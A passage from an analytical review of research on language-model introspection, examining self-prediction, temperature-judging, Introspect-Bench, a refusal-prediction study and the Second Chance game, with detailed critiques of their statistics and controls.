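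A second experiment replaced grammar with next-word prediction, which is what language models are built to do. Each of 4,000 items gave the start of a sentence and two possible final words, such as "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their" followed by "base" or "untrained". A quarter of the items came from Wikipedia and a quarter from recent news. Models tend to agree on these items because the right answer is obvious, so a model has little room to predict its own choices better than another model can. The other half therefore used grammatical but meaningless text and random strings of words, which have no correct answer and leave models freer to differ.

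The strictest comparison is among the OLMo models, which the developers trained several times at each of two sizes, using different seeds. The table shows how well a model's stated preferences correlated with the probabilities of other OLMo models, and how much the correlation changed when the model's own probabilities were used instead.

| Test | Correlation with other OLMo models | Change when the model is paired with itself |
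|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 disputed pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Next word, Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| Next word, news | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Next word, nonsense | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Next word, random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant. Restricting the analysis to models of at least 70 billion parameters did not produce a significant self-advantage either.

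This is weaker evidence against privileged access than it looks. Suppose a model's stated preferences are a noisy copy of its own probabilities, with a correlation of 0.20. If the noise is unrelated to another model's probabilities, the stated preferences will correlate with those probabilities at 0.20 multiplied by the similarity of the two models. For a twin with a similarity of 0.95, that gives 0.19. The model would be reading its own probabilities, yet its stated preferences would correlate with them only 0.01 more strongly than with its twin's, about the size of the differences in the table. The researchers could not statistically distinguish the seed variants' direct preferences from the model's own, so there was very little private information to detect. Their regression, which tests for a self-advantage after controlling for similarity, has the same problem, because similarity would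 account for the whole effect under this assumption.

Less close relatives provide a more telling comparison, because members of the same family differ measurably in their direct preferences. If a model's stated preferences were a noisy copy of its own direct preferences, they should track its relatives' preferences noticeably less well, but they did not on the disputed grammar pairs. After adjustment for similarity, stated preferences tracked other family members and unrelated models slightly better than expected, by about 0.05. This fits models answering from a general knowledge of English, which they all share.

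The questions may have encouraged models to answer from their knowledge of English instead of predicting their own choices. Only three of the eight wordings in the grammar experiment asked what the model itself would be likely to produce. The others asked which sentence was better, grammatical or acceptable, and a model can properly answer those from its knowledge of English. The researchers averaged over all the wordings, which could have hidden a modest self-advantage on the three about the model itself.

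Song and colleagues accept that larger closed models or another setting might give a positive result. They suggest that Binder and colleagues found an advantage because they fine-tuned their models and did not control for similarity. The two results don't conflict directly, since Binder and colleagues' models also did about as well as the most-common-answer baseline before fine-tuning.

An experiment on a different kind of self-knowledge shows that similarity between models does matter after fine-tuning. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, which are patterns in its internal activity that respond to particular kinds of text. Another program scored each description out of 100 by comparing it with a reference description. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features. Two close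 relatives did as well, with its predecessor Llama-3-8B scoring 77.0 and its instruction-tuned version 77.1. Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model of the same size, scored 70.3.

Llama-3.1-70B is far more capable than the 8B model but organises its internal activity differently. Its score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers trained a layer to translate the small model's activity into the larger model's. The advantage that Li and colleagues call privileged access therefore extends to a model's near relatives, and a less similar model can gain part of it through such a translation layer.

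Comparisons with other models can also hide an advantage. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a model's internal activity predicts the correctness of its answers better than another model's activity does. Overall, the other model's activity predicted correctness just as well, which the paper suggests is because models tend to be right and wrong on the same questions. On questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activity was the better predictor for factual knowledge but not for mathematics. One possible explanation is that models store different facts but find the same math problems difficult.

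### Whether a model can tell its own temperature

A model's own computation includes grammar and next-word preferences but not the sampling temperature, so temperature is a cleaner test of what the model can learn about itself only from the outside.

The decoder applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network's computation is the same at 0.5 and 1.5 until the decoder draws the first token. After that, the temperature affects the network only through the sampled words, which anyone reading the text can also see.

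Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini models about their own sampling temperature. When asked directly to estimate it, Gemini Pro 1.0 usually answered that it didn't have one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

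Comșa and Shanahan count a model's report of its own temperature, inferred from a sentence it wrote, as a minimal case of introspection. On their "lightweight" definition, a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state caused the report. The temperature shaped the sentence, and the model reasoned from the sentence to its report. They do not count as introspective Gemini's account of how it composed a poem, in which it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. That account most likely came from the many human descriptions of writing in the training data. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how often the temperature reports are right, though they note that some were wrong.

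Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object with an analogy in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now say correctly whether they have a fever, and their bodily state caused the report, but they haven't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

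In their first study, the researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, and then to judge their own temperature. The subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They ran each request three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of them also reported a high temperature more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants. The models were judging how odd the sentence was, which depended more on the request than on the temperature.

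In the second study of a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Song and colleagues asked all four models to judge the temperature at which a sentence was written, given the sentence and a description of the request. They used sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. The model that wrote the sentence was no more accurate than a different model, and neither did better than random guessing. This would be expected if the request determined the judgement, because each request was run equally often at low and high temperatures.

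A tie at chance level shows that these models lacked a useful way to judge their temperature. It is weaker evidence against an advantage in principle, which seems possible because how surprising a word is depends on the writer's own probabilities, even when everyone can see the word. In the earlier example of the three animals, the decoder draws "bat" 19% of the time at temperature 2 and 2% of the time at 0.5. A model with access to its own scores could infer from having written "bat" that the higher setting was about nine times as likely as the lower one, if it had no other reason to favour either. An outsider with different scores might find "bat" unremarkable.

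Some models do seem to compare their words with what they had been about to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, and asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. When he also inserted an activity pattern representing "bread" into the model's processing of the text before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Inserting the pattern after the reply had no such effect. The model was therefore drawing partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text. Models that could do this reliably might estimate their temperature better than an outsider could, but the four models in the temperature study did not.

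### What would count as introspection

These disputes are partly about evidence and partly about what "introspection" means. Song and colleagues propose that an AI system introspects when it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with unlimited computing power and a copy of the model could find out everything by running it. Song and colleagues have a practical motive, since a model's report adds nothing if an outside evaluator can learn as much from the same text.

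MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* adapts this idea by requiring that a model describe itself more consistently than a second model that has the same resources for training and answering and can see the first model's inputs and outputs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) also adapts it, calling a model's privileged access to a quantity "strict" when the model can reliably work out the quantity because its internal states encode it, but an outsider who sees only the model's input and output texts can't.

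Lindsey's more demanding definition has four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. The influence must also be internal, so a model that works out its state by reading its own output does not qualify. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. If researchers stimulate a model so that it is inclined to say "love", and it answers "I am thinking about love", the answer may only reflect that inclination. To test for recognition, Lindsey asks whether the model notices any unexpected thought. Answering "yes" requires a further step because "yes" is not the inserted word.

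By this standard the temperature reports fail the third condition. Self-prediction is harder to judge. Lindsey explains the advantage by a model's access to its own learned abstractions. This is compatible with the finding by Song, Mahowald and Hu, because having those abstractions is largely what makes a model similar to itself. But Lindsey's explanation doesn't require a model to be aware of its own processing, so he would call the ability self-modelling or self-simulation, and keep "introspection" for access to current internal states.

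*Can LLMs Introspect?* has a similar condition, called second-order computation, which requires the model to have a representation about another of its representations. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold could be accurate every time without having such a representation. Accuracy alone therefore can't establish second-order computation, and the paper argues that researchers will ultimately need evidence about the model's internal organisation. It accepts that Binder and colleagues' result meets the condition of privileged access, but notes that self-simulation would explain the result without any second-order representation.

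The table applies the main definitions to the two abilities.

| Definition | What it requires | Predicting one's own answers better than a trained rival | Judging one's temperature from one's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | An accurate report that the internal state caused | Probably counts, if the model simulates itself | Counts |
| Binder and colleagues | Access to facts about oneself that the training data don't imply | Counts | Counts, by the wording |
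| Song and colleagues | More reliability than an outsider can get for the same computation | Counts, if no equally cheap rival does as well | Does not count |
| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | Accuracy, causal dependence, an internal route and a representation of the state | Self-modelling, not shown to be introspection | Does not count |
| *Can LLMs Introspect?* | Privileged access and second-order computation | Not enough | Does not count |

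The temperature study's definition is the most useful for anyone who wants to use a model's forecasts of its own behaviour, because it requires those forecasts to be more reliable than an outsider's. A model could meet it by simulating itself without any awareness.

Two of the critics, Lederman and Mahowald (2026), have since found some evidence for a narrow kind of introspection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they studied models with a concept inserted into their internal activity, as in Lindsey's work. The models needed fewer tokens to detect that something had happened than to name the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to come earlier than their right ones. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models have an introspective mechanism that detects an anomaly but does not identify it. Even this is disputed, because *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that four open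 models often gave the same report when the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards a concept and nobody had directly altered their internal activity.

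## Predicting the next words and the outcome of one's own reasoning

Song, Mahowald and Hu tested models without fine-tuning, but on sentences the researchers had chosen. Naphade and colleagues also did not train their models in self-prediction, and they asked about text the models had yet to write. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, dates from March 2026 and has four tasks. In two of them, a model predicts its own output, either by naming a word in an answer it hasn't written or by forecasting which side of an ethical dilemma it will favour after reasoning about it. In the other two, it works backwards, from a text to its prompt or from a list of clues to a secret word. Those two matter here only because the researchers pooled all four tasks when they compared models.

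A model's policy π(a|s) is the probability it gives to each possible next token a after the text s. Under the benchmark's formal definition, a model is "f-introspective" for a property f of its policy if it can state f with high accuracy when it has to answer immediately. In the earlier example of the three animals, f could be the probability that the second letter of the answer is "a", and the model would have to reply "70%" without naming an animal first.

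Because f is a property of the whole distribution, a model can't lose points through one unlucky draw. But the definition doesn't require a model to predict itself better than an outside predictor can, so the researchers also had models predict each other, as Binder and colleagues did after fine-tuning.

The ban on written reasoning rules out only simulation on the page, and a model may still simulate its answer silently.

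### Naming a word in advance

The word task uses creative-writing requests from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the word the model actually writes in its answer at temperature 0, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

The position ranges from the first word to the tenth in the main text, but the appendix lists only the first three. This matters because accuracy is likely to fall steeply with distance, as it did for the GPT-4o that Binder's team trained. Naphade and colleagues give a single average over all positions. An average of 55% over three words could mean 90% on the first, 45% on the second and 30% on the third, while 55% over ten words would be remarkable for an untrained model. The first word is the weakest test, since a model that ignores the question and starts its answer will get it right.

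It is also unclear what the published scores measure. The results table lists ten models, from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, with a mean of 52.3%. An extra row labelled "Self Introspection" lists 54.55% without explanation. The researchers discuss the ten scores as if each model had predicted itself, but the scores more likely show how well each model predicted the others.

The models seem to have predicted their own words about 55% of the time and one another's between 38% and 60% of the time. The researchers describe Qwen3-235B as considerably worse than every other model at predicting itself, yet it has the fourth-highest average in the table, which would be surprising if the table measured self-prediction. The percentages also fit this reading. The 54.55% figure is six elevenths, which matches 300 correct predictions out of 550, or 50 prompts for each of the study's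 eleven models. The ten models' scores are all multiples of 0.2%, as they would be if each model had made 500 predictions, 50 for each of ten other models. The clue-guessing scores fit the same pattern with 49 words.

Chance can explain little of the remaining 45%. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Qwen3-235B answered a factual prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The runs produced 80 different answers, but all of them began with the same 102 tokens. A request for a story may produce more near ties between possible next words at the start, but it is implausible that almost half of the early words would change from run to run.

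The researchers also don't report a baseline score for always guessing the most common answer. Many stories and poems begin with the same few words. The prompt gives "The" as its example of a valid reply, so a model that copied the example would be right whenever the word in question was "the".

The researchers also asked how a model could acquire this ability without being trained for it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to use arbitrary words, drawn from a list of 50, as the first or second word of its reply. The model could then name the right words when asked questions it hadn't seen in training, such as "What will my first word likely be?" They take this to explain how ordinary training produces introspection. But they allowed only the 50 words as replies, so a model that ignored the question about its first word and began its answer would also have been right.

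### Forecasting a verdict

The dilemma task comes closest to forecasting a choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 750 dilemmas, one for each combination of six moral conflicts (such as loyalty against truth), five relationships, five settings and five complications. Each ends in a choice between A and B. Three judge models gave their probabilities of choosing each option, and the researchers kept the 196 dilemmas on which the judges disagreed most. By their measure, computed with natural logarithms, they would keep a dilemma if the judges gave A probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, but not if the probabilities were 80%, 50% and 20%.

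The researchers collected three sets of probabilities for each dilemma, averaging over ten runs. For the reasoned answer, p, the model thought step by step and then stated its probabilities of choosing A and B. For the forecast, p′, the researchers told the model it was about to reason at length, forbade it to do so yet, and asked what probabilities its "future self" would give. For the gut answer, p*, the model stated its probabilities straight away, with no mention of a future self.

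They compare these using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a forecast q is from the true probabilities p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Suppose that after reasoning a model gives A 80% and B 20%. Its gut answer was 50/50 and its forecast was 70/30.

- For the gut answer, the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193.
- For the forecast, it is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.107 − 0.081 = 0.026.

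Lower KL is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0 however evenly balanced the choice is, which is an advantage over accuracy on a single draw. However, KL rises steeply when a forecast is overconfident. In this example, a gut answer of 99/1 scores 0.43, worse than the 50/50 answer, even though it favours the more likely option. A forecast that gives 0% to an option with a nonzero probability scores infinity, and the researchers don't explain how they handle such cases.

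Their main result is for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. They varied its reasoning effort over five levels, from "none" to "xhigh". The forecasts were much closer to the reasoned answers than the gut answers were. They show this in a chart but give no figures in the text. They conclude that this "definitively shows that models latently have access to long-term policy behavior".

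### What the target measures

The target in this task is a probability that the model states after reasoning, which can be very different from how often it would choose each option. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o a distribution of 70% for one option and 30% for the other. GPT-4o answered 70/30 when asked to describe the distribution, but when asked to pick an option according to those probabilities, it picked the same one in all 200 calls.

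In *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), six models had to choose between two options with prescribed probabilities. Two newer models, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, also chose the more likely option when allowed to reason, each doing so in all 3,840 replies where the probabilities were unequal. Introspect-Bench differs in that the model forms its own probabilities, but its researchers don't check whether a model that states 70% for A would choose A 70% of the time. If it always chose A, a forecast of 70% would score a perfect 0 against its stated probabilities but 0.36 against its choices.

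Averaging also hides differences between runs. Five runs that end at 95% for A and five that end at 95% for B give the same 50/50 target as ten undecided runs. A model that forecasts 50% gets full credit in both cases, though individual runs usually end in a firm decision only in the first case.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate for any one dilemma. Foster puts the margin of error for an evenly balanced choice at about 9 percentage points with 120 replies and 4.5 with 480. The same formula gives about 31 points with ten. The margin for Introspect-Bench is at most that large, because stated probabilities can't vary more than all-or-nothing choices with the same average, and usually vary less.

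The comparison between forecast and gut answer is more robust, because the gap between their KL scores simplifies to:

KL(p‖p*) − KL(p‖p′) = Σ p_i ln(p′_i / p*_i)

Here p only weights the logarithms, so random errors in p raise the gap as often as they lower it and should largely cancel over 196 dilemmas. They don't cancel this way in the individual KL scores. If the target were the share of A in ten actual choices, even a perfect forecast would score about 0.05 on average, twice the score of the imperfect forecast in the example above.

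How much the runs vary also depends on the settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, developers can set this model's temperature only when reasoning effort is "none", so the ten runs at higher effort vary. Naphade and colleagues ran most of their generations at temperature 0. If that includes the runs at "none", those ten runs may be nearly identical.

### Self-knowledge or more careful thought

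GPT-5.2's forecasts may be closer to its reasoned answers than its gut answers are because the forecasting prompt makes it think harder about the dilemma. That prompt is longer and mentions a detailed step-by-step process. OpenAI advises developers who use GPT-5.2 without reasoning effort to prompt it to "think", because this improves its answers. A model that considered the dilemma more carefully would come closer to its reasoned answer without knowing anything about itself.

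The strength of this objection depends on which of the paper's two prompts produced the gut answers. One only asks for probabilities. The other first tells the model to "think carefully through the scenario", which would already have encouraged some of the same care.

Alternatively, the forecasting prompt may make the model's answers less extreme. In the example above, moving a gut answer from 99/1 to 85/15 cuts the KL divergence from 0.43 to less than 0.01. A model could make that change on every dilemma just because it expects that long reasoning generally leaves room for doubt.

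A model may also have little to forecast if its reasoning mostly confirms an answer it already has. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity from just before the reasoning began. On most tasks the classifiers predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activity along the direction the classifier had found often flipped the answer.

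Reasoning changes answers more often on some subjects than on others. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) forced a model to answer forecasting questions immediately, and these answers matched its usual reasoned answers on 67% of the questions. The match can be closer on moral questions. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave five models 100 scenarios with reasoning switched on and off. The majority verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for the most stable models and 9% for the least stable. Many of those scenarios were easy, but Introspect-Bench selects for controversy, so reasoning may change answers on that benchmark more often.

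Two controls would help separate these explanations. One is to ask for careful, moderate probabilities without mentioning a future self. The other is to have a different model forecast GPT-5.2's reasoned answers. Naphade and colleagues report neither, and GPT-5.2 was not among the eleven models in their cross-prediction tests.

### Spread-out attention

The researchers looked for a mechanism inside another model, Qwen3-32B. They first used the logit lens, which converts a model's state at a given layer into token probabilities to show which answer it would give if it stopped there. In their example, the gut run and the forecast run diverged at layer 60, near the end of the network.

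They then examined attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. At the last token of the prompt, the model's attention was more spread out in the forecast run, an effect they call attention diffusion. That token gave 5.9% of its attention to itself in the gut run and 0.8% in the forecast run. Over the dilemmas, the entropy of the attention (a measure of its spread) was on average 0.53 higher in the forecast runs (paired test, p < 10⁻¹²). If they used natural logarithms, that is like spreading attention evenly over 1.7 times as many tokens.

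To test whether attention diffusion causes the change in the answer, the researchers put the forecast run's attention pattern into the gut run. This reproduced 23.9% of the shift between the two runs, apparently in a single example dilemma. The result is causal evidence that attention at that layer matters, but it leaves about three quarters of the shift unexplained. The forecasting prompt is also longer, which by itself gives the model more tokens to attend to. The experiment also doesn't show that more diffuse attention makes forecasts more accurate.

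Naphade and colleagues conjecture that attention diffusion leads to "a more careful and broad analysis of the ethical dilemma", as written reasoning would. If they are right, this supports the explanation that the model simply thought harder, because a model can analyze a dilemma more broadly without representing its own tendencies.

### Comparison with other models

Naphade and colleagues compared each model's score at predicting itself with the average score of the other models at predicting it, across all four tasks. Models generally did better on themselves, with p = 0.021, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage. (The caption of the chart describes the comparison differently, as an average over the "best-scoring" other models.)

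If the ten named models' scores are indeed for predicting others, the table of results shows where the advantage lies.

| Task | Models predicting themselves | Average of ten models predicting others | Best of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a word | 54.6% | 52.3% | 60.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Forecasting the reasoned answer | 68.7% | 62.5% | 70.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Identifying the prompt | 39.1% | 43.4% | 60.7% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
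| Guessing a word from clues | 94.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% (GPT-4o) |

The only sizeable advantage, 6 percentage points, is on the dilemmas. The researchers don't explain how they turned KL divergence into a percentage for that task. On the two backward tasks, models did slightly worse with their own material than with other models'.

The average accuracy of the other models also obscures how well the strongest of them predicted. Llama 3.3 70B predicted other models' words more accurately than the models predicted their own, while Hermes 4 405B, at 38.2%, lowered the average. Under Song and colleagues' definition, self-prediction should be compared with the best outside predictor. This puts self-prediction at a slight disadvantage, because the highest of ten scores is partly due to luck and each model had a slightly different set of targets.

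In an appendix, the researchers adjust for general skill. They take the logarithm of each predictor's score on each target, then subtract the predictor's average and the target's average. If the remainder is positive when a model predicts itself, the model did better than its general skill and the target's difficulty would suggest. This adjustment accounts for weak predictors like Hermes, but it doesn't address the objection that a model resembles itself more than it resembles others.

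That objection is particularly strong for the dilemmas, because the researchers kept only those on which models disagreed. On such dilemmas, a model that forecasts verdicts by consulting its own opinion will often be right about itself and wrong about another model. Two of the three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were also among the models tested. The test lacks a comparison with each model's own gut answer. If the gut answer predicted the reasoned one as well as the forecast did, the 6-point advantage would show only that models tend to agree with themselves.

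## Predicting a refusal and avoiding an answer one has not seen

The dilemma task in Introspect-Bench compares one stated probability with another. Two other tests of models without special training measure the model's behavior instead. In Gondil's April 2026 refusal study, a model predicts whether it will refuse a request. In the Second Chance game, which Ackerman (2025) introduced in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, a model has to avoid repeating an answer that it can't see.

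Gondil used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, including weapons, drugs, fraud and hate speech. He graded them by harm from 1 to 5, with 100 requests at level 3, which he called borderline, and 50 at each other level. He added two paraphrases of each request, for a total of 900 prompts per model (somewhat more for Llama). He tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. With each prediction, the model also rated its confidence and the harmfulness of the request from 1 to 5.

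### Sensitivity and bias

Accuracy combines how well a predictor can distinguish upcoming refusals from upcoming answers with how readily it predicts a refusal when unsure. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which applies the theory to judging damaged buildings, describes the second as how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal.

In Gondil's study the signal is a refusal. The hit rate H is the share of refusals that the model had predicted, and the false alarm rate F is the share of answered requests for which it had predicted a refusal.

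The theory assumes that each request gives the predictor some amount of evidence that a refusal is coming. The evidence follows one bell curve for requests the model will refuse and another, centred lower, for requests it will answer. The predictor says "refuse" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both come from H and F:

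d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 requests and answers the rest.

- One predictor foresees 36 of the 40 refusals (90%) and raises 6 false alarms among the 60 answers (10%). Its d′ is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and its c is 0. It is right 90 times out of 100.
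- Another predictor foresees 39 of the 40 refusals (97.5%) but raises 16 false alarms (27%). Its d′ is 1.96 + 0.62 = 2.58 and its c is −0.67. It is right only 83 times.

The two predictors separate refusals from answers equally well. The second has a lower threshold (a negative c), which makes it less accurate.

### How well the four models did

The table gives Gondil's results. The last column follows from the three before it.

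| Model | d′ | c | Accuracy | Share of predictions at confidence 5 | Accuracy at confidence 5 | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 65.2% | 96.4% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% | 85.4% | 98.3% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% | 87.0% | 89.8% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 79.1% | 76.3% | 94% |

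Sonnet 4 had the highest sensitivity but was less accurate than Sonnet 4.5 because it expected to refuse too often. It raised 60 false alarms and missed only 3 refusals. Llama leaned the same way much more strongly. (Llama's figures don't quite fit together. Its d′ and c imply false alarms on 22% of the prompts it answered, but its accuracy on the requests it almost always answered implies about 31%.)

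Gondil doesn't report the most-common-answer baseline, but the d′, c and error counts are enough to calculate it for two of the models. Sonnet 4 refused about 236 of its 900 prompts and GPT-5.2 about 360. A predictor that always expected an answer would have scored 74% on Sonnet 4 and 60% on GPT-5.2, and both models scored well above that.

The confidence ratings were useful for some models and misleading for others. Sonnet 4.5 rated its confidence below 5 on a 1-to-5 scale for about 15% of its predictions, and those contained roughly two thirds of its errors. Gondil suggests sending such cases to a human reviewer. That would miss most of GPT-5.2's errors, since it made 80 of its 100 errors at full confidence. Llama was right more often when it was less sure, so reviewers would see the predictions that were more likely to be correct. Gondil also reports expected calibration error, the average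 gap between a predictor's confidence and its accuracy. It ranged from 0.017 for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.216 for Llama, though he doesn't explain how he converted the ratings into probabilities.

Accuracy also varied by topic. Gondil calls weapons the hardest topic for every model, with accuracies between 85.6% and 91.9%, but GPT-5.2 did worse on hate speech (82.2%) and fraud (84.4%). The Claude models were almost perfect on hate speech.

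### Requests that a model sometimes refuses

To find the boundary between refusing and complying, Gondil grouped requests by how often the model refused their different wordings. With three wordings per request, the share refused can only be none, one third, two thirds or all.

| Model's behaviour across the wordings | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
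| Usually answered | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Usually refused | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Always refused | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.2 had 75 mixed requests, a quarter of the total, and 70 to 77 of its 100 errors were on those requests. The Claude models had 32 to 38 mixed requests each.

Always guessing the more common outcome for a mixed request is right two times out of three, and GPT-5.2 did about that well. It may have refused those requests at random a third or two thirds of the time, in which case no predictor could have done much better. Or the wording may have determined whether it refused, in which case a perfect self-predictor would have scored 100%, and GPT-5.2 could not tell which wording it would refuse. The Claude models scored 75% to 79%, which hints that wording had some effect on their refusals, though each score is based on few prompts.

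Gondil found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60% and concludes that models are rarely undecided. But three wordings of a request can only give rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The one exception, a weapons request at 50%, must have had an even number of usable responses. A model that refused a request exactly half the time would give three matching responses a quarter of the time, which would make the request look settled. Otherwise the request would land in one of the mixed groups.

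Gondil also reports that sensitivity collapses at the boundary, with GPT-5.2's d′ falling 71%, from 1.78 on requests it always answered to 0.51 on those it usually answered. The 1.78 is largely an artefact of his correction for extreme rates. To avoid infinite values when a rate is 0 or 1, he adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of refusals, a standard correction that *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) also uses. A model that never refuses has no hit rate to measure, but the correction gives it a hit rate of 0.5 divided by 1, or 50%, whatever it predicted. Since z(50%) is 0, d′ then depends only on the false alarm rate, and GPT-5.2's rate of 3.6% gives a d′ of about 1.8.

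The 0.51 measures something narrower than the overall 2.40. Across all requests, a model can score well by telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Within the mixed groups, it has to predict which wordings of the same request it will refuse.

### No reruns and no rival

Gondil never sent the same prompt to a model twice and doesn't give the temperature, so the limit that chance puts on prediction accuracy is unknown. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested smaller models, running 876 harmful requests on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of response (refusal, partial answer or full answer) across the 20 runs.

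For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority of the five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overestimate the ceiling on prediction accuracy, because the single run is one of the five that make up the majority. If GPT-5.2 varied as much as Llama did at temperature 1, its accuracy of 88.9% would be close to the ceiling. If it varied as little as Llama did at temperature 0, about ten points of its error would come from poor prediction rather than from variation between runs. Neither Llama figure applies directly to GPT-5.2, because all of Larsen's requests were harmful and many of Gondil's were not.

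Some of the measured error may also come from the labels. Gondil used a language model to sort the responses. He checked 100 of them by hand but reports full agreement only for clearly safe requests. His main analysis counts a partial refusal as a refusal, though "Will you refuse?" has no obvious right answer when a model would decline only part of a request. When he counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped to 56.8%, while Llama's stayed at 79.7%.

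The larger gap is that the study didn't have another model predict these refusals, so it can't show privileged access. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, had already trained a simple classifier to predict from the question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse, and it was 76% accurate.

An outsider could probably do much better than that on Gondil's requests by using his harm levels. He reports that models refused 0.3% of level 3 requests and 57% of level 4 requests. These appear to be Sonnet 4's rates, because they match its total of about 236 refusals if it also refused level 5 requests and answered level 1 and 2 requests nearly every time. A rule that predicts a refusal at levels 4 and 5 and an answer otherwise would then be right about 93% of the time, and Sonnet 4 predicted itself with 93.0% accuracy. So a person who had graded the requests for harm and knew roughly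 at which level Sonnet 4 starts refusing would have matched it without access to its workings.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* reports the same problem in a different experiment. Researchers had shown models sentences with labels computed from the models' own internal activity and asked them to label new sentences. The models could do this, but classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. When the labels no longer matched the meaning of the task, the models' accuracy fell close to chance.

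### Choosing again without seeing the first choice

The Second Chance game tests a model's behavior rather than asking it to describe itself. Ackerman first collected each model's answers to 447 difficult science questions and 500 factual ones, in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. He then showed the model a question again with its earlier answer removed, told it that the answer had been wrong (whether or not it was) and asked for a different one. The model succeeds if the new answer differs from the old. He compares this to retaking a test after forgetting one's answers, with a sheet that shows only which ones were wrong. A sensible test-taker would see which answer comes to mind and then choose something else.

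He made the original answers as repeatable as he could. Depending on the model, he set the temperature to 0, took the most probable option, or sampled repeatedly and took the most common answer. The model therefore has to avoid its usual answer, not one from an unlikely draw.

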